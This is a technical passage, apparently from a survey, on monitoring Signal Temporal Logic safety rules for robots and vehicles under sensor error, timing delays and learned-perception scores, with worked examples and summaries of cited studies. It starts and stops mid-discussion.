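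*Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators* (2024) uses the equivalence in the opposite direction, to compute a robustness value with a yes-or-no monitor. It starts with the range between the lowest and highest values any predicate takes, tests whether the formula still holds when tightened by the midpoint, and keeps halving the range.

### Why a premise loosens while its conclusion tightens

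Many safety rules have the form "if a person is near, drive slowly", and it is easy to apply the margin to these rules in the wrong direction. Suppose the rule is "whenever a person is within 3.0 m, drive at 0.5 m/s or less". The distance estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 m and the speed estimate by up to 0.1 m/s.

"If p then q" means "not p, or q", so the premise is negated. To prove that the rule holds at a given moment, the monitor must show that the person is more than 3.0 m away or that the robot is slow enough. An estimated distance above 3.5 m is enough to show the first, and an estimated speed of at most 0.4 m/s is enough to show the second. Written as an implication, the test is "if the estimated distance is at most 3.5 m, then the estimated speed is at most 0.4 m/s", which has a wider premise and a stricter conclusion than the original rule.

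| | If the distance is at most | then the speed must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 3.0 m | 0.5 m/s |
| Passing this test on the estimates proves that the rule holds | 3.5 m | 0.4 m/s |
| Failing this test on the estimates proves that the rule fails | 2.5 m | 0.6 m/s |

If an engineer tightened both parts as written, the distance in the premise would shrink to 2.5 m. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s with a person an estimated 2.8 m away would then pass, because the premise would be false. But the person could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.3 m away, so the robot may well be breaking the rule.

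Lowering a threshold can make one condition easier to meet and another harder. Visconti and colleagues monitor a simulated engine controller under the rule "if the air–fuel ratio is more than 0.1 from its reference value, it comes back to less than 0.1 from it within one second". If the measured deviation could be wrong by 0.02, the test for proving that the rule holds would use 0.08 in both places. In the premise, 0.08 makes the rule apply more often, and in the conclusion it makes the rule harder to satisfy.

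That formula uses one quantity in both directions. In such cases, Sadraddini and Belta split the predicate into two copies, one with each sign, which at worst doubles the number of predicates. Each copy then gets its own worst-case error, although a single reading cannot be both too high and too low. The result is still reliable, but it can be more cautious than necessary.

### A separate margin for each predicate

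So far a single error bound e has covered every predicate, so the least accurate estimate sets the margin for all the others. Suppose the robot must keep its distance and stay below a speed limit. The clearance predicate is 0.4 with an error of at most 0.3, and the speed predicate is 0.6 with an error of at most 0.5.

With a shared bound, e has to be 0.5. The conjunction scores min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the verdict is undecided. With separate bounds, the true clearance score is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the true speed score is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Both predicates hold, so the conjunction is safe with a margin of at least 0.1. The shared bound left the verdict undecided only because it applied the speed sensor's error bound to the clearance reading.

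Separate margins never give a worse result than a shared one, because in a formula without "not", subtracting less from a predicate can't lower the robustness value. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) prove in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* that raising each predicate function by its own positive amount raises the robustness value by at least the smallest of those amounts. Lowering each function by its own margin therefore lowers the value by at least the smallest margin and, by the earlier induction, at most the largest. In the example, the value fell by 0.3, the lower end of that range.

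Dividing each predicate function by its own error bound, as the previous section suggested for mixed units, gives the same safe verdict. The ratios, 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, both exceed 1. Unlike division, subtraction also works when one sensor is exact and its error bound is 0.

Margins can also vary between readings. Suppose the camera is accurate to 0.2 m for estimated clearances below 2 m, and to 0.8 m otherwise. The five values of h in the running example then have lower bounds of 1.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, so the rule holds with 0.2 m to spare. A uniform margin of 0.8 m would have left it undecided. As with a shared bound, all the bounds must hold at the same time.

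Sadraddini and Belta use margins that depend on both the predicate and the time step to plan for a system with disturbances. For each predicate at each future step, they compute the lowest value the disturbances could produce, then require the formula to hold when every predicate takes its lowest value. Testing only the extreme disturbances can miss a violation. Suppose a rule requires y ≥ 0 at at least one of two steps, and disturbances can produce any pair of values on the line segment from (2, −3) to (−3, 2). Both endpoints satisfy the rule, but the midpoint, (−0.5, −0.5), violates it. The pair of lowest values, (−3, −3), also violates the rule, so the method correctly concludes that the rule is not guaranteed.

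In their simulation, a controlled object had to visit each of two regions on opposite sides of the origin at least once in any five consecutive steps. With disturbances of up to 0.2, a controller that ignored them sometimes broke the rule, while one that planned for the lowest values never did. With disturbances of up to 0.5, the second controller could not find a plan that satisfied the rule in the worst case, partly because the planning horizon was long and uncertainty accumulates with every predicted step.

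### Interval signal temporal logic

Keeping track of which predicates to tighten and which to loosen is tedious in a long formula. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, automate it by replacing each number with an interval. A predicate function now returns a lower and an upper bound, and the operators combine these bounds as follows:

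- "not" turns [a, b] into [−b, −a];
- the interval minimum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [min(a, c), min(b, d)];
- the interval maximum is [max(a, c), max(b, d)].

"Always" takes the interval minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the interval maximum. The verdict is true if the whole final interval is at or above 0, false if the whole interval is below 0, and undefined otherwise. With an error of 0.5 m, the five readings in the running example become [1.5, 2.5], [0.6, 1.6], [−0.1, 0.9], [0.4, 1.4] and [1.1, 2.1]. Their interval minimum is [−0.1, 0.9], so the verdict is undefined, which agrees with the margin theorem.

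The rule "if a person is near, drive slowly" means "not near, or slow". Applying "not" to an interval changes the sign of both ends and swaps them. For a person at an estimated 3.2 m, "near" has the value 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, or [−0.7, 0.3] with the distance error, so "not near" is [−0.3, 0.7]. An estimated speed of 0.3 m/s gives "slow" the interval [0.1, 0.3]. The interval maximum of the two is [0.1, 0.7]. Its lower end is positive, so the rule holds whether or not the person is within 3.0 m.

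Baird and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound. If the true signal stays within its intervals at every step, the true robustness value lies within the computed interval. A verdict of true or false is therefore correct, while an undefined verdict implies nothing about the formula. The proof requires only that each operation's output interval contain every result that its inputs allow. A chain of such operations has the same property.

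Predicates need the property too, and computing them at the two ends of an interval is not always enough. If a person's sideways offset lies between −1 and 2 m, squaring the ends gives 1 and 4. But the offset could be 0, so the correct interval for the square is [0, 4]. The predicate itself can also be uncertain. In a · x − b ≥ 0, a and b can be intervals as well as x, which covers a rule whose threshold is known only approximately.

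The computed interval may be wider than the true range of robustness values. For example, x might lie between −3 and 3, and the formula might be "x is at least −1, or x is at most 1". The predicate functions, x + 1 and 1 − x, both range over [−2, 4], so the interval maximum is also [−2, 4] and the verdict is undecided. But the true robustness is the larger of x + 1 and 1 − x at the same x, which equals 1 + |x| and is never below 1. The lower bound of −2 would require x to be −3 in the first function and 3 in the second.

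Baird and colleagues identify a class of formulas for which this cannot happen. If no predicate function decreases as the signal rises, each predicate's interval is as tight as possible, and the formula contains no "not", then the final interval is also as tight as possible. This is because all the predicates reach their lowest values on the same signal, the one that stays at the lower end of its interval throughout, so the lower bound is a value that can occur. The same holds for the upper bound. "Always at least 1.0 m" belongs to this class when clearance is the signal.

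*Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) concludes that monitors based on recursive robustness are sound and fast but incomplete, because they can return an inconclusive verdict when the answer is determined. The paper credits Visconti and colleagues with a complete alternative, but their published rules are also incomplete. They represent "unknown" by 0, "not" by a change of sign and "or" by a maximum, so "p or not p" is unknown whenever p is.

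In one of their two demonstrations, Baird and colleagues monitored a recording of a miniature blimp, with errors of 0.020 m in position and 0.075 m/s in velocity. The specification required the blimp to be outside a central square, or to leave it within 3 seconds and stay out for 2. It also required the blimp's speed to fall to 2 m/s or below within 3 seconds. The monitor showed that the blimp's controller regularly broke the specification. Each step took 0.0073 seconds, about twice the 0.0035 seconds for ordinary robustness, as expected when computing two bounds instead of one.

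In the other demonstration, a controller had to make a simulated object leave the band between 0.7 and 1.3 within 4 seconds and, whenever the object was outside, return it within 2 seconds and keep it there for 2 seconds. The edges of the band were uncertain, and no single choice of edges was cautious for both requirements, because leaving is hardest when the band is wide and returning is hardest when it is narrow. The controller kept the lower bound of the robustness interval at or above 0, so it did not need to choose fixed edges.

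To measure how much too wide the intervals were, the researchers removed the uncertainty about the edges and compared the intervals with exact ones. The two matched at 107 of 119 steps, and the computed intervals were at most 10% too wide at 116. Computing the interval took about a tenth of the time of the exact calculation. Choosing a control input took 0.46 seconds per step, compared with 0.15 seconds without any uncertainty. The simulated steps were 0.25 seconds apart, so this version was too slow to control a real object at that rate.

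*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) derives its intervals from simulated trajectories. It first estimates the set of states that a system may reach at each time step, then finds the smallest and largest value of each predicate over that set. For a simulated quadrotor with height and speed limits, the robustness interval was [0.035, 0.131], so the specification held. Estimating the interval directly from the robustness values of 1,500 trajectories gave [0.063, 0.120], which is a little over half as wide. The first method gives a wider interval but requires no new simulations when the specification changes.

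### Missing readings and readings still to come

The same interval arithmetic can express uncertainty about how a signal will continue. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) monitor simulations while they are still running. They treat the values received so far as exact and let future values range over everything physically possible. The result, which they call a robust satisfaction interval, is meant to contain the robustness value for every possible continuation of the signal. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) gives the verdict as true if the lower bound is above 0, false if the upper bound is below 0, and unknown otherwise.

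The table applies this to the running example. The sensor reads from 0 to 10 m, so a future value of h can be anything from −1 to 9. The last column adds a 0.5 m error to each reading that has arrived.

| Readings so far | Exact readings | Readings with an error of up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 2.0] | [−1, 2.5] |
| 3 | [−1, 0.4] | [−1, 0.9] |
| 5 | [0.4, 0.4] | [−0.1, 0.9] |

With exact readings, the interval shrinks to a point once the window is complete, and the verdict is then definite unless the value is 0. Sensor error can leave an interval that still contains 0 after the last reading, and waiting longer will not change that. If a log records both this case and an incomplete window as "unknown", its reader cannot tell whether further readings could settle the verdict.

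An unfinished signal can still get a definite verdict. One reading that is certainly below 1.0 m settles an "always" rule, whatever follows. Deshmukh and colleagues used this to stop simulations early, which saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments. Their rules do not give the exact range of possible robustness values for every formula, although they state that they do. For "x is above 0, or it is not", the robustness is |x|, which is never negative, but the rules give a negative lower bound whenever a future x could have either sign.

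Visconti and colleagues attach the intervals to the signal itself, so a single method covers noisy, missing and late readings. A missing value becomes an interval from −∞ to +∞, which the monitor narrows if the measurement arrives. They applied the method to nitrogen dioxide levels in Lombardy, where more than 80 stations report hourly but sometimes miss a reading. The rule required the level to fall below 400 µg/m³ at some point in every three-hour window.

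One station, in the town of Rezzato, had six gaps in its data over ten days. Three were too short to hide a violation, so the rule certainly held. The verdict for the other three was undecided. The researchers then checked whether any station within 10 km was below the limit, which left only one gap, on 20 March, as a likely violation. Filling the gaps by interpolation would have given a definite verdict for every gap, but with no guarantee that it was correct.

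The method assumes that every update is correct, so each new interval must lie inside the one it replaces. A learned detector may not meet this requirement. If it places a person between 1.0 and 2.0 m away and later revises its estimate for the same moment to between 2.2 and 2.8 m, at least one of the intervals is wrong, and the logic provides no way to tell which.

### What to do with an undecided verdict

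The designer has to choose how the system responds to an undecided verdict, and the sensible choice depends on which mistake is worse. Krasowski and colleagues show both options in a simulated encounter between two ships heading towards each other. Their formula describes the danger, so "true" means that a collision is possible. In one version, the ship began to evade as soon as the upper bound became positive, which treats an undecided verdict as danger. In the other, it waited until the whole interval was positive. The early manoeuvres led to runs of 142 time steps and the late ones to runs of 147, so in this case caution did not lengthen the encounter. For a rule that describes safety, the cautious default is to treat the situation as safe only when the lower bound is at least 0.

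Waiting is reasonable when the missing information is still to come, but some verdicts stay unknown however long the monitor runs. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example "no error ever occurs". The monitor returns "false" if it observes an error and "true" if it observes an event that rules out all future errors. If neither happens, the verdict remains unknown.

When measurement error causes an undecided verdict, a better measurement can help. Because the final interval is computed with minimums and maximums, each end comes from a particular predicate at a particular moment, which makes it easy to find the reading to improve. In the running example, both ends come from the third reading, so improving the other four would change nothing. Krasowski and colleagues record these moments for their intervals. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems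 against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) similarly marks the periods when a predicate is uncertain and refines the predicted states to resolve them. A robot can also slow down to take another image or consult a second sensor before it acts.

A robot that has to act while the verdict is still undecided needs a fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, separates three steps: withholding permission for the proposed movement, carrying out a feasible fallback, and checking whether the task can continue. A robot carrying a mug might put it down, but only if there is a suitable surface within reach. According to the survey, a single sensing failure can invalidate both the original permission and the fallback. For example, a camera that gives the wrong distance to a person may also give the wrong distance to the table where the robot would put the mug.

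A robot that takes only actions with a safe verdict can also get stuck. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) identifies states that are not unsafe but in which the safety filter cannot certify any action. Its safety proof assumes that the filtered controller never reaches such a state from its starting point. A designer who relies on such a proof has to check that assumption or specify an action for the robot to take in those states.

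Sadraddini and Belta offer one such action for planners. When no plan satisfies the formula in the worst case, their controller adds the same amount to every predicate value and looks for the plan that needs the smallest addition. By the argument for tightening, this is the plan with the highest worst-case robustness value. If that value is −0.2, the formula may fail, but adding 0.2 to every predicate value would be enough to make it hold. The robot can then keep moving in the least risky way available. It no longer has a guarantee, and the monitor should still report the verdict as undecided.

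## Errors that persist and errors of timing

A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle gets every distance wrong in the same direction. The intervals in the previous section lose that information, because they allow the error in each reading to take any value regardless of the others. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, keep it by splitting the error into two parts:

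reading at step t = true value at step t + o + nₜ.

The offset o is unknown but stays the same for the whole recording, while the noise nₜ takes a new value at every step. Each has its own bound, and sensor data sheets routinely list both bounds.

The two bounds add up to the error bound e of the previous sections, so any safe or unsafe verdict based on e remains correct. Using the bounds separately can also settle some cases that e leaves undecided. Suppose a quantity must stay between 2 and 5, and a sensor with an offset of at most 0.5 and no noise reads 1.8 at one step and 5.2 at another. The first true value lies between 1.3 and 2.3, and the second between 4.7 and 5.7. Each could be within the required range, so interval evaluation returns "undecided".

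The first true value is at least 2 only if the sensor reads at least 0.2 too low, and the second is at most 5 only if it reads at least 0.2 too high. No single offset meets both conditions, so at least one true value was outside the band and the rule certainly failed, although the monitor cannot determine at which step.

Subtracting the readings gives the same answer faster. The offset cancels, so the true values are 3.4 apart and cannot both lie within a band 3 wide. If each reading also has noise of up to n, the true values are still at least 3.4 − 2n apart, so the violation remains certain as long as n is below 0.2.

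Finkbeiner and colleagues use the same band in their example, with offset and noise each at most 0.5. Two of the readings are 5.7 and 2.6, and the paper states that no combination of offset and noise puts both true values in the band. The published numbers do not support this, because an offset of 0.3, with noise of 0.5 in the first reading and 0 in the second, gives true values of 4.9 and 2.3, which are both in the band. To prove a violation, the readings would have to differ by more than 4, which is the band's width of 3 plus twice the maximum noise of 0.5, but they differ by 3.1. A second reading of 1.6 would have proved a violation.

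Separating a constant offset from the rest of the error does not help with a rule that limits a quantity on one side only. For "always at least 1.0 m", the worst case is a camera that reads as high as possible at every step, which a constant offset allows. The separation becomes useful once other evidence reveals the offset.

Suppose the 0.5 m error in the running example consists of an offset of up to 0.4 m and noise of up to 0.1 m. Before the encounter, a laser scanner accurate to 0.05 m measures the distance to an object as 2.00 m, while the camera reads 1.90 m. The camera's offset must then lie between −0.25 and 0.05 m. When the camera later reads 1.4 m, the true clearance is at least 1.4 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 1.25 m, so the verdict changes from undecided to safe.

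### Exact monitoring

Finkbeiner and colleagues define what a monitor should achieve with uncertain readings by considering every signal that could be the true one, given the readings and their error bounds.

- A monitor is sound if it returns "true" only when all these signals satisfy the formula, and "false" only when all of them violate it.
- It is complete if it always returns some verdict, including "inconclusive".
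- It is conclusive if it returns "inconclusive" only when at least one of the signals satisfies the formula and at least one violates it.
- It is exact if it is sound, complete and conclusive.

A monitor that always answers "inconclusive" is sound and complete but useless, which is why the third condition matters. (The previous section used "incomplete" for monitors that fail this third condition.)

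Their exact monitor turns the question into a set of constraints:

1. Introduce one unknown for each sensor's offset and one for the noise in each reading, all within their bounds.
2. Add an equation that links each true value to its reading.
3. Introduce a true-or-false variable for each part of the formula at each step, and link these variables by the rules of the logic.
4. Ask a solver whether the constraints have a solution in which the formula holds, and then whether they have one in which it fails.

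If both solutions exist, the verdict is inconclusive. If only one exists, it gives the verdict. When several sensors measure the same quantity, sometimes neither solution exists. The readings then contradict the error model, so at least one of the assumed bounds is wrong.

The first two steps use affine arithmetic, which writes an uncertain number as a known part plus multiples of named unknowns. If x is 5 + u, with u between −1 and 1, then x − x is 0. Interval arithmetic records only that x lies between 4 and 6, so it gives [−2, 2] for x − x. Tracking the unknowns by name also resolves formulas such as "x is at least −1, or x is at most 1", which intervals left undecided in the previous section. The exactness proof requires predicates that are linear in the signals.

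The method can also include equations for how the system moves, which help when readings are missing. In the paper's second example, the state rotates by 45 degrees per step, with a disturbance of up to 0.1, and the rule requires one coordinate, y, to stay at or above 0.2 for five steps. The sensor measures y only at the first and last steps. The solver correctly finds a violation, but the violation doesn't depend on the readings. Four steps rotate the state by half a circle, which reverses the sign of y, and the disturbances can add at most 0.24. If y starts at 0.2 or more, it therefore ends at about 0.04 or less, below the required 0.2.

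Exact monitoring is NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. To prove this, Finkbeiner and colleagues turn any such formula into a monitoring problem. They replace each variable x with the predicate x > 0 and its negation with x < 0, then give the monitor a noisy reading of 0 for every variable, so each could be positive or negative. The proof needs only noise, so the problem is just as hard without an offset. They add that the proof relies on readings that carry no information, and that real systems are very unlikely to have sensors like this. One solver took 9.4 milliseconds on their second example, and they judged real-time use practical.

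Later results on longer recordings are less encouraging. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) applied the same error model to a language for computing running quantities from sensor data. On a recorded test drive with about 5,500 events, the solver did not finish within an hour.

In an example from the same paper, analysis of a complete recording proved a violation that a step-by-step monitor had missed. A warehouse robot computes its position by adding up measured distances. Every measurement has the same calibration error, of up to 0.9, plus its own noise of up to 0.1. The monitor raised no alarm because it was set to do so only when more than 65% of the range of possible positions lay outside the permitted area. But the robot could have been inside the area at the first point only if the calibration error was positive,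 and the measurement at the fifth point ruled that out.

A monitor that runs indefinitely also needs more and more memory, because every noisy reading adds another unknown. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) merges the unknowns into a simpler set that still contains every possible true state. This keeps memory bounded but makes the monitor somewhat less precise.

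### Do learned detectors have a constant bias?

*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists bounded bias, noise and sudden jumps among the common errors of driving perception. In *Everybody Tracking Every Body*, Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much error persists in a tracking network that estimates body poses from video. Across 180,931 frames, its joint rotations were wrong by 17.1 degrees on average, and about 49% of that error was a constant offset within each stretch of video.

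The errors in successive frames had a correlation of 0.826. If the correlation decayed geometrically with the time between frames, averaging 100 frames would help about as much as averaging 10 independent ones. Averaging would not reduce the constant part of the error.

Those figures are for rotations. For distances, *MetricPose* (Zhu, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely source of persistent error. A single camera cannot distinguish a small person nearby from a large person farther away, so a network relies on the body sizes in its training data. It may place a child at the distance where an adult would look the same size, and so overestimate the clearance. In a simulation with a small figure 5 m from the camera, the pose model SAM 3D Body misjudged the distance by more than 4 m. The paper's own model, which also used a depth sensor, was wrong by about 7 cm.

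A child stays the same size from frame to frame, so this error probably lasts as long as the child is in view, though that is inferred from its cause and is not a measured result. The error would also be a constant factor rather than a constant offset, because a network that judges someone to be 1.5 times their true height also places them at 1.5 times their true distance. A constant factor cancels when one reading is divided by another, so the ratio of two readings equals the ratio of the true distances. If a robot must follow a child at 2 to 3 m and its readings range from 2.4 to 4.0 m, the ratio of the largest to the smallest is 1.67. Distances within the band have a ratio of at most 1.5, so the robot left the band whatever the factor was.

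Some roadside cameras convert image positions into distances along the ground. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) shows that small mistakes in setting up these cameras cause errors that grow roughly with the square of the distance.

Wrongly assuming that an error persists can produce a false proof. If the supposedly constant offset changes because a different person walks into view, two readings that seemed to contradict each other may both be compatible with the rule. Interval verdicts are still correct as long as each total error stays within its bound, so an engineer who has not tested whether the offset is constant should use the intervals.

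### Late readings

A distance reading can be correct for the moment the image was taken but out of date by the time the monitor receives it. Suppose the gap between a robot and a person is shrinking at 5 m/s, and the detector takes 0.2 s to process an image. When the monitor receives a reading of 2.5 m, the gap has already shrunk by 5 × 0.2 = 1 m, to 1.5 m.

An engineer who knows the highest possible closing speed can cover the delay with a distance margin, here 1 m. The same margin then applies to slow encounters, although at 0.5 m/s the delay causes an error of only 0.1 m. The margin is also too small when the signal jumps. If a person steps out from behind a van and the clearance falls from 10 m to 2 m between two frames, a detector that is one frame late is briefly wrong by 8 m.

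Errors in distance can also cause errors in timing. If somebody walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s and the estimated distance is 0.5 m too high, the monitor is one second late in detecting that the person has come within 3.0 m.

This matters most for rules with deadlines, such as "whenever a person comes within 3.0 m, slow to 0.5 m/s within 1 s". If detection can be 0.3 s late, a robot that slows down 0.8 s after detection appears to comply but may have taken 1.1 s. Shortening the deadline to 0.7 s covers the delay, just as raising a threshold covers an error in distance. Planners can add a similar margin for conditions that must last. The planner in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tolerates some timing error by making a condition hold for longer than the rule requires.

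Temporal robustness measures how much timing error a signal can tolerate. At a given moment, it is the longest time, looking either forwards or backwards, over which the verdict stays the same. Its sign follows the same convention as the robustness degree. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler introduced the idea in 2010, and Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues analysed it in detail in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022).

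How much timing error a rule tolerates depends on whether all the signals shift together. Suppose a gate is open from step 3 to step 10, a robot is in the gateway from step 5 to step 7, and the rule is that the gate must be open whenever the robot is there. A clock error that shifts both equally does no harm. If the gate and the robot can each be early or late independently, the rule tolerates errors of only one step. With errors of two steps, the robot could enter at step 3 and the gate could open at step 5.

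Rodionova and colleagues call timing shifts synchronous when all predicates shift by the same amount, and asynchronous when each can shift by a different amount. They prove that the synchronous tolerance is always at least as large as the asynchronous one. Quantities that a detector reads from the same image usually share a delay, but readings from separate sensors may not.

### Errors in distance and time together

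Temporal robustness and the robustness degree (also called spatial robustness) are each computed as if the other kind of error were zero. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, show that reporting the two scores together therefore overstates what the signal can tolerate.

Suppose a rule requires at least 1.0 m of clearance at a certain moment, when the true clearance is 3.0 m and falling at 5 m/s. With perfect timing, the rule tolerates a distance error of 2 m. With perfect distances, it tolerates a delay of 0.4 s. But a 0.4 s delay uses up the whole 2 m, so the rule cannot tolerate both at once. The combinations it can tolerate are:

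| Delay | Largest distance error the rule tolerates as well |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.0 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.5 m |
| 0.4 s | 0 m |

These rows lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of combinations in which neither tolerance can increase without reducing the other. Schön and Lindemann define spatiotemporal robustness as this frontier. A combination is tolerable if the formula holds under every spatial error and every time shift within its bounds. If the formula fails on the original signal, no combination is tolerable, so the frontier does not measure how badly the signal violates the formula.

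The distance error that a delay causes depends on how fast the signal is changing, so no fixed conversion between seconds and metres works for every signal. Time therefore cannot simply be treated as another spatial coordinate.

Computing the exact frontier of a whole formula is usually too hard, so Schön and Lindemann compute a cautious version from the predicates upwards. For each predicate and each step, they do the following:

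1. Start with no time shift and record the predicate's spatial robustness.
2. Allow shifts of up to one step, then two, and so on, each time recording the smallest spatial robustness that any permitted shift produces.
3. Stop when the predicate fails under some permitted shift.

This gives a curve of spatial tolerance against time shift. "And" and "always" take the lowest curve at each shift, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. The formula must contain no "not", which engineers can remove with the rewriting described in the previous section. Schön and Lindemann prove that every combination of spatial error and time shift on or below the final curve is tolerable, although the true limit may be higher.

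Evaluating the predicates takes most of the computing time. If three coordinates can each shift independently by up to 50 steps in either direction, there are 101³, or about a million, combinations of shifts. The algorithm avoids some repetition by checking only the new combinations each time the limit increases.

Schön and Lindemann analysed the simulated flight of an F-16 fighter jet. The jet had to avoid a no-fly zone, clear a threat corridor by step 581, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet between steps 1349 and 1649. For time shifts of fewer than about 30 steps, the climb left the least room for spatial error. For larger shifts, the deadline for clearing the corridor left the least. An ordinary robustness value is calculated with no time shift, so it would have identified only the climb as the limiting requirement. The three requirements took about 70 seconds to analyse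 on a laptop, and combining them took 0.0001 seconds.

The other study used a recording from the Waymo Open Dataset in which a vehicle passes a crossroads moments before a pedestrian crosses. The rule required them to stay at least 1 m apart. When the timing of both could vary, the spatial tolerance fell almost linearly as the time shift grew, but the slope was not proportional to their relative speed. With the pedestrian fixed at a point on the pavement, the relationship was no longer linear. The two analyses took 0.67 and 0.03 seconds.

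The general method lets each coordinate shift separately, so it may combine a vehicle's eastward position at one moment with its northward position at another, producing a point where the vehicle may never have been. Schön and Lindemann note that shifting the coordinates together gives more accurate estimates and takes less computation. Shifting them together suits a detector that reads both coordinates from one image, since a late image delays both equally.

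## Learned scores that can serve as distances

Assigning a verdict of safe, unsafe or undecided requires an error bound in the same units as the predicate function. This is easy when the function measures clearance in metres, but many networks output a unitless score, and a higher score does not necessarily mean more room before a violation. Such a score can serve as a margin only under certain conditions.

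1. The network imitates a target function that is at least zero exactly when the predicate is true.
2. The output differs from that target by at most a known amount e, in the output's own units.
3. The target has a bounded slope, so a small change in the world cannot change it by much.

The first two conditions are enough for a monitor's verdict, because the induction for robustness values relies only on them. The third allows a score r to be converted into a physical distance of r/L, where L is the slope bound.

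A gentle slope also helps planners, which search for better actions by following small changes in the score. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds robot instructions from a library of predicates, each a measured quantity minus a threshold. Any predicate that its controller optimises must be differentiable or have a smooth substitute, but one used only by the monitor, such as "the gripper has released the object", can jump in value. Differentiability alone is a weak requirement, because a differentiable function can still be extremely steep.

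### Quantities in physical units

A network that estimates a position or a clearance meets the conditions most directly. The target is a physical quantity minus a threshold, its slope is known, and the error is measurable, either physically or in simulation.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, had a simulated robot arm push a cube 9 cm wide across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide, without touching the centre cell. The planner received only camera images and the arm's joint readings. A world model predicted the latent state after each push, and a small additional network called a probe read the cube's position from that state.

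The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average. The median error was 1.9 cm, the 90th percentile 6.7 cm and the 99th percentile 19 cm. Moving the position by 1 cm changes the distance to the forbidden cell by at most 1 cm, so these figures also bound the error in that distance.

When the planner used the predicted positions without a safety margin, the arm kept the whole cube out of the forbidden cell in 64.7% of runs. Enlarging the cube's outline by a margin of 4 cm raised this to 88.7%, close to the 93% achieved with exact positions. More than a tenth of the prediction errors were larger than 4 cm, but an error does no harm when the cube is far from the forbidden cell. A margin of 19 cm would cover 99% of the errors, but it is impossible here because no point on the grid is that far from the centre cell.

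This approach requires training images labeled with the correct value. A simulator or a laser scanner can supply clearances, but no instrument measures how close an open bag is to spilling.

### Classifier scores

People can still label images of the bag as "spilled" or "not spilled", and a classifier trained on those labels returns a score between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 gives a number with the right sign, but its size is not necessarily a safety margin.

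For example, suppose two classifiers judge whether a person is at least 1.0 m away, and both do so perfectly. If c is the clearance in metres, their scores after the subtraction are

1/(1 + e^(−k·(c − 1))) − 0.5,

with k = 2 for classifier A and k = 20 for classifier B.

| Clearance | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | −0.05 | −0.38 |
| 1.1 m | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 1.4 m | 0.19 | 0.4997 |
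| 2.0 m | 0.38 | 0.5000 |
| 3.0 m | 0.48 | 0.5000 |

Classifiers A and B give the same verdict in every case, but a score of 0.38 means a margin of 1 m for A and 10 cm for B. Beyond 1.4 m, B's score is saturated. It barely changes, so it no longer distinguishes a person 2 m away from one across the street.

Both curves are steepest at the threshold, where the slope is k/4, or 0.5 per metre for A and 5 per metre for B. Neither score can exceed 0.5, so dividing a score by the maximum slope guarantees a tolerance of at most 1 m for A and 0.1 m for B, however far away the person is. If the network's perceived clearance can be wrong by 0.5 m, B can never support a safe verdict. A can support one once its score reaches 0.25, at a perceived clearance of 1.55 m, which is only slightly more than the 1.5 m that an estimate in metres would require.

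Removing the S-shaped curve leaves 2(c − 1) and 20(c − 1), which no longer saturate but still differ by a factor of ten. Converting them to metres requires the steepness k, which can only be found from measured distances. Training doesn't determine k when a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, because a steeper curve then always lowers the usual loss, and k depends on when the engineer stops training.

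Better calibration would not make a classifier's probabilities usable as distances. If a classifier is well calibrated, 90% of the images it scores at 0.9 are safe. The score describes how likely an image is to be safe given what it shows, which depends on image quality as well as distance. An image of a person 5 m away in thick fog may score lower than one of a person 1.1 m away in clear light. The same problem affects the distances between embeddings that Kapoor and colleagues use as predicates.

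### Robustness from simulated futures

Another way to get a graded score from a yes-or-no predicate is to count how often it keeps its truth value in simulated futures. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) does this for predicates from German motorway rules, such as "these two vehicles are in the same lane" and "this vehicle brakes abruptly". A hand-written distance for these predicates ignores how the vehicles are moving. For example, two cars that overlap one lane by 30 cm get the same score whether one is drifting out of the lane or holding its course.

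The calculation for one predicate at one moment works as follows.

1. Sample 1,000 possible trajectories of the controlled vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds. Each ends at a randomly chosen speed and sideways position, and a smooth curve connects it to the present state. Discard those that the vehicle could not physically drive.
2. Take the other vehicles' movements from the recording.
3. At each time step, find the share of these futures in which the predicate has the same truth value as now, and average over the steps. Call the result P.
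4. Rescale P to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values found in the data. Make the result negative if the predicate is false now.

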